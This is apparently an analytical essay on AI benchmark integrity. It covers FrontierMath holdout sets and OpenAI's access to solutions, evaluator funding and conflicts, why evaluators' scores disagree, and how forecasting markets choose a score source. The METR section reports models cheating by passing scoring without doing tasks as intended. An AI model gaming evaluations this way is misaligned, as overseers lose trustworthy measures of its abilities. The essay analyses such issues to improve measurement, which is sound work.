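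The problems may also differ in difficulty. Glazer said Epoch AI was choosing the holdout problems at random from a larger set it was about to add to the benchmark. If so, they are comparable with the rest of that set, but not necessarily with the older problems. Testing another developer's model on both groups would show whether the holdout problems are harder. If Claude or Gemini also did ten points worse on them, OpenAI's access couldn't be the reason.

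On Tier 4, by contrast, OpenAI's models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 held-out problems and only 7 of the 28 that OpenAI had. Epoch AI says this difference isn't significant either, though it is close (p ≈ 0.07 with an exact test for small samples). In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, and Epoch AI reports that five of them were held out. These two results aren't independent, since a problem that is easy for one OpenAI model is probably easy for the next.

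Tier 4 also addresses Romer's main objection to the original holdout set, which was that withholding the solutions achieved little because a company with the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI had neither the statements nor the solutions for the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, and its models did at least as well on them as on the other Tier 4 problems.

None of this tests o3, since both models came later. For o3, a holdout set of about 50 problems would have been large enough to detect outright cheating. If the model had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had solutions to and 10% of the others, the gap would have been about three standard errors.

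The comparison is almost useless for GPT-6 Astra, because the model probably missed at most one private problem in scoring the 98% that OpenAI advertised on the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI didn't have all the problems, so it couldn't have run that test without Epoch AI's help. The correction removed seven private problems, but at least 13 held-out ones remain, so OpenAI's access to the others can't explain much of the score.

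In November 2026, Epoch AI's disclosure alongside the corrected benchmark mentioned only "a subset" and linked to a conflict of interest statement. Readers who don't follow the link can't tell how large the subset is. Before the correction, it included about 82% of the solutions in Tiers 1–3.

### Epoch AI's other clients

OpenAI isn't the only developer that Epoch AI works with. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists these projects for AI companies whose models it also tests:

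| Company | Projects listed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25), auditing its data (2026), a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024/25), model evaluations (2025), testing the AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

The page doesn't give the amounts. Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so the companies presumably paid for most of this work. But most of its income still comes from donors, above all the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which has given about $48 million since 2022, more than 95% of the donations listed with an amount. Losing one developer's business would therefore hurt Epoch AI much less than losing this donor.

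Having several competing clients also makes it harder for an evaluator to favour one, because the others would object. It doesn't protect against interests that all the clients share, such as a preference for benchmarks on which AI looks impressive. Epoch AI discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry as a whole. It says that before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

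The test of Google's AI co-mathematician shows why a single label can't describe an evaluator's independence. Google was the client, but a rival company owned most or all of the problems, and Google never saw them. The score depended on Google only for funding and access to the system.

### Benchmarks with no answers to leak

Two newer parts of the FrontierMath project avoid the dispute over answers by using unsolved problems. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, models must produce solutions that a program, called a verifier, can check. Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers but commits on its *FrontierMath* page to granting access uniformly and never exclusively to one organization. This fixes the unequal access that OpenAI had with the original benchmark.

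The other, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A developer can study the problems but can't train on their solutions, because none exist yet. If it paid mathematicians to find one, that solution would be a new mathematical result and would probably not stay secret for the sake of a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed Tier 4, solved two of the 68, according to henry.

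Such benchmarks lose a problem each time one is solved, and scores close to zero, such as 2 out of 68, are little help in comparing models.

### Other evaluators

#### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and chooses the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. Other organizations own some of those benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, so Artificial Analysis doesn't control who has seen the tasks. It can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before launch, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

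Artificial Analysis's commercial position deserves the most scrutiny. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an evaluator which also sells access or consulting may subtly shape its benchmarks to favour paying clients, even without reporting a false score. Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its index in September, and a slightly different choice of benchmarks could have put either model first. This isn't evidence that Artificial Analysis favours anyone, but readers of a commercial ranking should want to know which ranked companies are also customers.

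#### The ARC Prize Foundation

ARC Prize owns its puzzles and hides some of them from all developers, which makes it more independent in ownership and access to answers than Epoch AI is with FrontierMath. Both organizations are nonprofits, so nonprofit status doesn't settle which is more financially independent.

ARC Prize depends on developers for access before a launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling it "the best model we've ever tested". An evaluator gets a lot of publicity from a launch post, and may worry that it won't be invited again if it publishes harsh results. But ARC Prize also published the much lower score from its Standard harness and said that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove that a model has reached artificial general intelligence, neither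 of which helped OpenAI's marketing.

#### Government institutes

Government institutes get their funding from taxpayers, so they have less financial reason to please a developer. Their weak point is access. The UK AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it or is legally required to. The terms of that access may also limit what the institute can publish, and a government may have its own reasons to keep a result about dangerous capabilities secret.

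Truong and colleagues describe an older government programme that comes close to passing all six tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates face recognition software on images it withholds from vendors, often even after the evaluation ends. It tests every vendor's software on the same data in the same environment, and publishes detailed results.

An institute can't easily copy this for a closed language model, because the developer could record every question sent to its API, as Truong and colleagues point out. The evaluator can therefore be sure that a private benchmark question is new to the developer only the first time it uses the question, unless it can run the model on its own computers or trusts the developer not to keep the data.

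## Why independent evaluators disagree with one another

Evaluators with no stake in a model still get different scores for it. *Evaluation Cards* found that three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Most of that range comes from a copied figure that may belong to a different test, but the remaining difference is harder to dismiss.

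### GPT-5 on MATH-500

Artificial Analysis ran the test that produced the 98.9%. *Evaluation Cards* credits the 84.7% to LLM Stats, a website that collects scores. LLM Stats' *MATH-500* lists 32 models, all with unverified, developer-reported scores, so the site copies its figures.

The only OpenAI model on that list appears not to be GPT-5, because it costs $3 per million input tokens and accepts 128,000 tokens of text, while GPT-5 costs $1.25 and accepts 400,000. LLM Stats may have removed a GPT-5 entry since June, but it is at least as likely that the software behind *Evaluation Cards* misidentified the benchmark, as it often does. The 84.7% could be GPT-5's score on another mathematics benchmark.

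*Evaluation Cards* doesn't name the third organisation. Vals AI has also run GPT-5 on a test of this name, and its *MATH 500* gives a score of 96.0%. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* currently lists 99.4%, at high reasoning effort. The 98.9% may come from another effort setting, and it must be an average of at least two runs, since a single run on 500 problems can only give multiples of 0.2%. The scores from the two evaluators that we know ran a test therefore differ by 3.4 points, not 14.

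They didn't use the same problems, though. Both tests take 500 problems from the larger MATH benchmark, but Artificial Analysis uses a published selection and Vals AI made its own. The data noise doesn't cancel in this case, so the standard error of the gap has to include it:

√( 0.960 × 0.040 / 500 + 0.994 × 0.006 / 500 ) ≈ 0.9 points

The gap is more than three times as large, so two random selections would rarely produce it. The evaluators may also grade differently. Answers in MATH are often formulas, and a grader has to recognise when two formulas are equivalent. Vals AI took its grading code from a dataset called PRM800K because it found the original MATH code less reliable. Vals AI's prompt also includes a worked example.

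### Scores and settings side by side

We can compare Vals AI's GPT-5 scores with those of two other evaluators, because Vals AI tested the model on one benchmark that Epoch AI also ran and on another that Artificial Analysis ran. The table also includes Grok 4 and o3 and lists the settings used for each score.

| Model and benchmark | Evaluator | Score (%) | Harness | Reasoning effort | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
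| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | 84.5 | Inspect | not given | usually 16 |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | Vals AI | 85.6 | its own | high | at least 2 |
| Grok 4, GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | 87.0 | Inspect | not given | usually 16 |
| Grok 4, GPQA Diamond | Vals AI | 88.1 | its own | not given | at least 2 |
| GPT-5, MATH-500 | Artificial Analysis | 99.4 | its own | high | not given |
| GPT-5, MATH-500 | Vals AI | 96.0 | its own, with PRM800K grading | high | not given |
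| o3, MATH-500 | Artificial Analysis | 99.2 | its own | not given | not given |
| o3, MATH-500 | Vals AI | 94.6 | its own, with PRM800K grading | not given | not given |

The effort setting for GPT-5 comes from Vals AI's *GPT 5*, which lists one configuration for the model. We infer "at least 2" runs because no single run on 198 questions can give 85.6% or 88.1%.

On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI and Vals AI agree to within about a point. Both used the same 198 questions, so only the variation between runs matters. With the variance estimated earlier for GPT-5 (about 1.9 for one run) and two runs by Vals AI, the gap has a standard error of about 1.0 points, so a gap of 1.1 points is what we'd expect from chance.

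On MATH-500, Vals AI's scores are lower than Artificial Analysis' by 3.4 points for GPT-5, 4.6 for o3 and 5.0 for the smaller Grok 3 mini, which scored 94.2% on Vals AI's test and 99.2% on Artificial Analysis'. Since Vals AI's scores are lower for all three models, the cause is probably something that affected all of them, such as harder problems or stricter grading. Determining which would require the models' answers to individual problems.

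### Different scores from one evaluator

Vals AI's MATH 500 page lists "Grok 3 Mini Reasoning" twice, with scores of 94.2% and 70.2%. The two entries have the same price, but the lower-scoring one answered in less than half the time, so they are probably the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. Copying the score from the wrong row would introduce an error of 24 percentage points.

Two entries can also differ by chance. LayerLens' *GPT-5 on AIME 2025* gives 96.7% on the 30-problem competition set, first among 140 models. LayerLens' *GPT-5 (high) on AIME 2025* gives 90.0%, in sixteenth place. The "high" entry has two fewer correct answers, although more reasoning effort should help if it has any effect. If the two runs differed on only two problems, both differences would favour the same entry half the time by chance alone.

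The choice of scaffold also affects independent evaluators' scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Princeton's HAL lists GPT-5 Medium at 26.67% in one scaffold and 11.11% in another (*GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*).

### Epoch AI's revised SWE-bench Verified runs

In early 2026 Epoch AI changed its setup for SWE-bench Verified and ran models again. Many scores rose. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post based on Epoch AI's list of changes, describes four of them:

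- better tools for running commands and editing files
- the removal of problems with unstable tests
- small changes to the prompt and the way Epoch AI counts tokens
- additional runs in other organisations' scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex

Epoch AI made these changes at the same time, so the new scores don't show how much each change contributed. Removing 16 problems can't raise a score by more than about three points, so any rise beyond that must have come from the tools, the prompt or chance.

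The old scores measured how well a model could fix bugs with a weaker set of tools. So a chart that combines old and new runs would show a jump in AI progress at the date of the revision, and a model that Epoch AI tested only with the old setup would look worse than it is.

Epoch AI's scores still differed from developers' scores after the revision. According to the blog gu-log, GPT-5.1 scores 68% in Epoch AI's scaffold, while OpenAI reports 76.3%. The blog attributes the whole gap to the scaffold. A scaffold could plausibly account for eight points, but nobody has isolated the cause, and the two organisations may have scored different problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, for example, leaves 23 of the 500 problems out of GPT-5's score, as OpenAI also did for o3.

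### Versions of the Intelligence Index

GPT-6 Astra has scored both 61 and 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The model didn't get worse. Artificial Analysis changed the index, which is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the model's score on each test and w is the test's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers the index for every model.

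Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its test suite on September 4, removing GPQA Diamond and adding two tests of professional work. One of these, GDP.pdf, asks questions about long documents and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. Astra scored 33.2% on it, the highest of any model. Within days, version 4.3 of the suite replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and swapped a customer-service test for one about automating business workflows.

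Terminal-Bench kept its 10% weight in the index, so we can estimate the effect of switching from version 2.1 to version 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.8% on version 2.1 in Vals AI's test and 39.9% on version 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's test. The switch alone would lower Sol's index by 0.10 × (85.8 − 39.9), or about 4.6 points. Claude Fable 5 fell from 64.9 in June to 50 on version 4.3 of the index, although Anthropic's changes to its safeguards may account for some of that drop.

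If the updates had lowered every model's score equally, readers could have adjusted for them. They also changed the gaps between models:

| Version of the index | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| At Astra's launch | similar performance |
| 4.2 | 4 points ahead |
| 4.3 | 6 points ahead |

OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* contains the launch assessment. On version 4.3, Astra's 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for 1.9 of the six points.

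Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. GPQA Diamond was saturated, and the first update doubled the weight of tests with private tasks or answers to 40%, which makes the index harder to game. The company says it had been building a new version for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches.

The timing is still awkward because Artificial Analysis changed the index just after ranking a widely anticipated model level with its predecessor. An evaluator that revises a test after a surprising result can end up choosing the version that gives the result it expected. There is no sign that Artificial Analysis selected tests to favour Astra, since Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.2. It could avoid suspicion by announcing the dates and contents of updates before testing the models they will affect.

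Smaller updates change scores less. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its grading in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point, though Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Artificial Analysis also publishes two Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Astra, 59% in its Intelligence Index and 56% in its Coding Agent Index, where the model runs in Codex. Sol's scores are 40% and 37%. If both indexes average three runs, as the Intelligence Index does, each gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, given the variation assumed earlier for this benchmark. Either three-point gap could be due to chance or to a small effect of the scaffold.

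Raschka's model gallery copies its index totals from Artificial Analysis's pages. If a page shows an estimate because testing isn't finished, the gallery copies the estimate, and a reader may mistake it for an independent measurement.

### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long each task takes skilled people and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

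METR published figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated by passing the scoring without doing the task as intended. Counting these attempts as failures should give the lowest figure, excluding them the middle one, and counting them as successes the highest.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest because small changes in the success rate produce large changes in the time horizon. Suppose the success rate falls by five percentage points each time the task length doubles. If reclassifying the cheating raises the success rate by 20 points at every length, the rate falls to 50% four doublings later, at tasks 16 times as long.

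Each way of counting attempts in which the model cheated has some justification. Counting them as failures makes sense because a customer who needed the work done would have got nothing useful from them, but it understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, leaving them out removes failures and makes the horizon too long. Counting them as successes is the hardest to defend as a measure of useful work, though it shows what the score would be if nobody had checked for cheating.

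### HELM results compared answer by answer

Total scores can't show which questions two runs scored differently on, so Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared the score for each question with HELM's official record. They found several different problems.

The two runs could not be compared on Entity-Matching, where a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The rerun used the same HELM recipe but selected different examples, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. Both runs would have carried the same benchmark name, and readers could not have detected the difference from the totals.

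In the official run of a synthetic reasoning test, Pythia, an open model, returned empty answers and scored zero. In the rerun, it produced answers and scored low, but above zero. Batzner and colleagues attribute the official result to a fault in how the model was served.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for each model, which is consistent with random sampling of the models' words. Some smaller mismatches remain unexplained. The shared record format makes such differences visible, but evaluators can't always use it to identify the cause if nobody recorded how the model was served.

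The WikiFact result also shows that two runs can have almost the same total score even when dozens of answers have changed. Suppose two runs cover the same 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, and get the same mark on 92% of them. The other 80 could make the totals differ by as much as eight percentage points, but if each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the typical difference is √80 ≈ 9 questions, or 0.9 points.

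### Error, chance and choice

We can sort these disagreements by how the evaluator would respond if it learned the cause. It would correct an error, repeat the run to reduce the effect of chance, and stand by a legitimate choice.

| Disagreement | Probable cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's 84.7% on MATH-500 | Score from another test | Error |
| Pythia's zero on HELM | Empty answers | Error |
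| Unmatched Entity-Matching examples | Rows in a different order | Error |
| GPT-5 at 96.7% and 90.0% on AIME 2025 | Two answers out of 30 | Chance |
| Mismatched WikiFact scores | Random sampling | Chance |
| Astra at 61 and 53 | Different tests and weights | Choice |
| METR's three time horizons | Treatment of cheating | Choice |

Some choices are hard to spot because two measures share a name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues show that one common script calculates it per token and another per word:

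token perplexity = e^(total loss / number of tokens)

word perplexity = e^(total loss / number of words)

Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.5 per token and 8.8 per word, calculated from the same total loss on the same text. OPT-6.7B, an older model, has a perplexity of 10.9 per token and 12.3 per word. Its perplexity is about twice Llama's per token but only 40% higher per word, because the two models split text into tokens differently. Both measures are valid, but mixing them in one table makes the comparison wrong.

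Errors and choices aren't always easy to tell apart. Artificial Analysis used to fail some correct programs on SciCode, a scientific programming test, because they ran too slowly. It treated this as a fault and fixed it in version 4.2, but an evaluator interested in efficient code could reasonably have kept the time limit. Epoch AI's revision of SWE-bench Verified involved both, since removing unstable problems corrects an error and improving the tools is a choice about elicitation. The gap between Vals AI's and Artificial Analysis's MATH-500 scores can't be classified until someone compares the problems and the grading.

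### Averaging evaluators' scores

An obvious response to all this disagreement is to average the scores. Whether that helps depends on what separates them:

evaluator's score = model's true score in that evaluator's setup + error + chance

Averaging evaluators' scores works best when the scores differ by chance. If four evaluators each run the same questions once, their average varies half as much from run to run as a single score. But neither averaging across evaluators nor repeated runs by one evaluator can remove the effect of which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

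Averaging also reduces errors, but less reliably. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, two evaluators measured 96.0% and 99.4%, but averaging these with a third figure, 84.7%, gives 93.4%, which is lower than either measurement. The median, 96.0%, is less affected by a single bad figure, unless several websites have copied it. Many errors, such as failed requests, empty answers and overly strict answer formats, lower scores, so an average of scores with these faults will still be too low.

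Averaging results from different legitimate choices produces a number that is hard to interpret. If we take the highest of METR's three figures to be exactly 270 hours, their mean is about 117 hours, their geometric mean about 60 and their median 71. A reader who averages them to avoid deciding how to count cheating still has to decide which average to use. The midpoint of Astra's two headline ARC-AGI-3 scores is about 81%, which neither harness produced.

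Averaging scores over several scaffolds can help a company that doesn't know which one its staff will use and wants a model that does well in most of them. But those scaffolds have to resemble the ones its staff might use. Evaluators choose scaffolds for other reasons, such as cost and comparability, so an average of their published scores doesn't represent any particular group of users.

Averages can also distort rankings when evaluators test different models. GPT-5's two measured MATH-500 scores average 97.7%. Suppose that only Artificial Analysis tests a new model, and it gets 98.5%. The new model would rank above GPT-5 even though it scored lower than GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's test. One remedy is to adjust for how much lower each evaluator's scores usually are. Vals AI's scores are 4.3 points lower on average for the three models above, but the gap ranges from 3.4 to 5.0, and that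 variation is too large to rank models that are a point apart. Comparing models within one evaluator's results avoids the problem.

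## How forecasting questions name the source of a score

Because published scores differ, whoever writes a forecasting question about a benchmark must decide whose score counts. Questions about FrontierMath have relied on the developer's announcement, a named evaluator, the highest score anyone reports, a third-party adjudicator, or credible reports and expert consensus. The choice can reverse the answer, as it does for a question on whether o3 would score at least 20% by April 30, 2025.

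Most of these questions ran on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the person who creates a question often resolves it.

### The developer's announcement

Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* resolved on "the score OpenAI publicly claims for o3 after its release". If OpenAI and Epoch AI both published a score, OpenAI's would count. If OpenAI published several, the highest would count. The model could use Python and the web. The creator excluded the 25.2% score from December because the released version might do much better.

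At one point, traders on Manifold gave only a 6% chance that o3 would score below 30% on FrontierMath. Then OpenAI released o3 without a FrontierMath score. The market's creator had promised to use their best judgment if OpenAI published nothing within two weeks, and on May 14 they resolved the market to "Less than 30%". In the comments, the creator called it unfortunate to have to rely on Epoch AI's 10%, because Epoch AI's scores were substantially lower than OpenAI's. They reasoned that without new information it was fair to assume o3 hadn't improved much since December.

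This fallback was easy to apply because 25.2% and 10% are both below 30%. If one of the market's ranges had ended at 20%, the creator would have had to choose between a score they had declared irrelevant and one they had ranked second. The creator had also announced plans to trade in the market, so that choice could have decided the outcome of their own bet.

### A named evaluator

Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* required a score "officially reported or acknowledged by Epoch AI" on the full benchmark, not a subset. Both conditions are ambiguous. Epoch AI has discussed OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini, which it did not measure, and a trader could call that an acknowledgement. Epoch AI's own scores normally cover only the private problems, so under a literal reading they come from a subset.

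Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* accepted only results in the Tier 4 section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath page, and counted accuracy on a single attempt. Naming this source settles most questions about the harness, because traders know the score will come from Epoch AI's setup. When the market opened, the best model was o4-mini, with three of 48 problems solved (6.25%).

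It also makes the answer depend on Epoch AI's schedule. For example, Epoch AI's manual run of GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record from 19% to 31%, which in this market is a move from the 10–20% range to the 30–40% range. If a model comes out in December and technical problems delay its test until January, the wording leaves unclear whether the score counts.

A question can be even more specific about where to find a score, so that two people who look it up should find the same number. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) directed forecasters to the "ARC-AGI-2" column of one table on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The question was to resolve once ARC Prize announced the winners.

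### The highest figure anyone reports

Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* asked for "the highest publicly reported score" by any AI model that year. A rule like this doesn't depend on one organisation's schedule, but somebody has to find every report, which is difficult. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told their survey respondents the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 35%, because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

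The highest figure may also come from a more generous scoring method. One trader in the Manifold market cited a score of 49% for ChatGPT Agent "with 16 tries", which counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeded. The average for a single attempt was 27%. The market had separate ranges for scores below 40% and for 40–74%, so its outcome could have depended on which figure was used.

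On Metaculus, a site where people publish forecasts without betting on them, one forecaster cited the same recent 49% as a reason for a higher probability on the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* Another cited the absence of tools as a reason for a lower one, although Epoch AI's standard setup includes Python. The question resolved no, and the threshold was so high that neither misunderstanding affected the result.

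The creator of another market never chose between the highest reported score and Epoch AI's. Traders in Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* bet on which statements, such as "Developed by OpenAI", would be true of the best model at the end of 2025. In November the creator asked in the comments whether to use the highest reported score, as one trader had assumed, or Epoch AI's evaluation, which had a weaker scaffold. The creator hoped there would be no ambiguity and proposed that, if there was, "someone uninvolved" would guess which model was really the best.

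The two readings could have selected different models. If the year had ended with o3-mini's 32% as the highest reported score and GPT-5 at the top of Epoch AI's results, the first reading would have made "Part of the o1 family of models" true, and the second would have made "Part of the GPT-N family" true. The market resolved on January 1 in favour of OpenAI and the GPT family, with the o1 family marked false.

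### A third party that adjudicates

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey from November 2024 to January 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Manifold turned one of the questions into a market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, with the rule "This resolution will use AI Digest as its source". Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, decided which scores counted.

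The rules allowed scaffolds, tools and extra computation, but a system couldn't submit several answers and keep the best. It also couldn't have an unfair advantage over the people it was compared with, such as internet access they lacked, or cost more to run than paying people to reach the same score.

#### A trial resolution of o3

On an earlier version of the market, a trader asked Lifland how he would resolve it if the year were ending in December 2024, just after the o3 announcement. The trader's own guess was 5–10%, based on the darker bar in OpenAI's chart. Lifland tried to work out which score o3 could reach at human cost. He guessed the cost per problem for two scores:

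| Score | AI cost | Human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $20 | $200 |
| 25% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

At 8% the AI is cheaper, and at 25% people are. Somewhere in between, the costs match. Let t be the fraction of the way from 8% to 25%, and assume that costs rise by a constant factor for each extra point:

20 × 500ᵗ = 200 × 5ᵗ

This gives 100ᵗ = 10, so t = ½ and the score is about 16%. Lifland then decided he had probably misread an Epoch AI employee's remark about OpenAI's spending. He also dropped an adjustment for problem difficulty. These changes made the AI costs $7 and $1,200 and moved the crossing point to about 24%, although OpenAI had published nothing new.

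Binksmith and colleagues listed the 24% in the survey but noted that it was unconfirmed because the cost was uncertain. They were stricter about SWE-bench Verified and refused to count OpenAI's 71.7% for the unreleased o3, because it was the best of five attempts and a working programmer can't check several solutions against the hidden tests.

#### The traders' dispute

A Manifold trader asked whether the resolution source was Epoch AI's leaderboard, and why the previous market had already resolved above 30%. Another replied that AI Digest would decide, and that the earlier market had resolved based on the 32% OpenAI reported for o3-mini. He added that Manifold might have to reverse that resolution if AI Digest didn't accept the score.

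The first trader objected that companies have a strong incentive to inflate their scores, and that a score is useful only for comparison with others obtained in the same way. He compared OpenAI's figure to an SAT score from someone who had unlimited time, internet access and ten tries. The second trader was about 95% sure that the 32% was real. He argued that letting a system think longer is not malpractice, as throwing out its worst runs would be, and that complete AI systems will matter more than the models inside them.

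During the argument, Epoch AI posted its comparison of developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own. This didn't settle the dispute, because the first trader thought GPQA Diamond was the benchmark companies were least likely to cheat on.

The market's wording favoured the second trader because it referred to "an AI system" and allowed any scaffold. But it also set a cost limit, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed what the o3-mini run cost, so the first trader had a case too and Lifland would have to decide.

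#### The figure AI Digest used

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that AI Digest settled the survey question at 40.7%. The number came from Epoch AI's evaluations and matches 118 correct answers on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Respondents' median forecast was 40%. On Manifold, where betting continued after Epoch AI's October 2025 post about a best single run of 29%, traders put the probability of the range containing 40.7% at 9% and that of the range below 35% at 57%.

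Respondents who answered after the o3 announcement had seen a starting figure of 24%, based on OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI's tests determined the result. Epoch AI's highest reported score for o3 is 18.7%. A forecaster who expected a gain of 16 points would have predicted about 40% starting from 24%, but about 35% starting from 18.7%. The median forecast made after the announcement was about 10% too high, and the change of source may have contributed to the error. Epoch AI attributes the error to respondents reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

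AI Digest's other answers involved similar compromises. Its question on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was about the original seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 used to resolve it covers only five. Two of the newest models were not tested and might have scored higher. The final figure for OSWorld changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. The survey gave human performance as 72.4%, so the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether AI had beaten it would have changed from no to yes.

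#### Metaculus question 30751

The survey question also ran on Metaculus as number 30751, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). It opened on December 4, 2024, before OpenAI announced o3, and was scheduled to resolve one day after it closed, which leaves very little time for an outside evaluator to test a model released in late December. When 15 people had forecast, their median was 65.7%. The latest estimate, with 22 forecasters, is 42.4%, less than two points above AI Digest's figure.

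Lifland explained in a comment under this question which scores he would count, and a Manifold trader linked to the comment to settle the dispute there. The Manifold rules did not include his explanation.

#### The 2026 version

AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The answer to its FrontierMath question is "the highest reported accuracy", but Lifland makes the final decision. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* copies the question.

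The new rules also replace the improvised cost estimate with a procedure. Rank the n problems by what it would cost people to solve them, from c₁ for the cheapest to cₙ for the most expensive. A system that solves k problems may spend at most:

budget = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ + (n − k) × cₖ

Suppose four problems would cost $100, $200, $400 and $1,000 for people to solve. An AI system that solves any two of them has a budget of 100 + 200 + 2 × 200 = $700. If it costs more than that, the score doesn't count. To apply the formula, the adjudicator needs to know what the developer spent, which OpenAI didn't disclose for o3.

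When the best models had solved about 40% of Tier 4, traders saw a 4% chance of a final score of at least 90%. GPT-6 Astra has since passed 90% by both OpenAI's figure and Epoch AI's, so the answer doesn't depend on which figure is used. It still depends on the cost limit and on whether the corrected Tier 4 is about as hard as the old one.

### Credible reports and expert consensus

Manifold's question *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* accepted any credible report, including blog posts and preprints, and its creator decided which results were valid. It resolved yes on January 31, 2025, the day OpenAI published a score of 32% for o3-mini. Epoch AI later measured 11%.

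If the rule had named Epoch AI, the answer would have been the same, because Epoch AI's best score for 2025 was above 30%. But its best single run was still at 29% in October, so the market would have stayed open at least eight months longer. Under the actual rule, someone who bet on no and expected independent confirmation lost immediately.

Manifold's *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* named no source. Its description contained only a passage from Epoch AI's launch announcement. Traders pointed to the 32%, one of them asked the site's moderators to step in, and the market resolved yes on February 20. Another trader had noticed that OpenAI's post reported 5.8% for an older model on a single attempt, while the original FrontierMath paper reported scores below 2% for every model. That trader asked whether the evaluations were consistent, but the rules gave no way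 to take the objection into account.

The market on the top score of 2025 also required "a rough consensus of AI experts" to accept the score. The creator didn't specify which experts, or how many could disagree. This condition might exclude an obviously faulty result, but it wouldn't have settled whether o3-mini's 32% should count, because people who followed the subject closely disagreed about it.

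### One question under each rule

Consider the question "Will o3 score at least 20% on FrontierMath by April 30, 2025?" OpenAI had announced 25.2% in December 2024, and Epoch AI published about 10% on April 18. The rules give these answers:

| Rule | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement, at any time | 25.2% | Yes |
| Developer's announcement, after release only | None | Creator decides |
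| Epoch AI | About 10% | No |
| Highest reported figure | 25.2% | Yes |
| AI Digest | 24%, unconfirmed | Probably yes |
| Credible reports or expert consensus | 25.2% or about 10% | Disputed |

AI Digest's answer is the least predictable. It would have been no under Lifland's first estimate of 16%, but it is yes under his revised estimate of 24%. Binksmith and colleagues were still using 24% on May 8, almost three weeks after Epoch AI published its score. But AI Digest later relied on Epoch AI's evaluations for the final result, and if it had done so in April, the answer would have been no.

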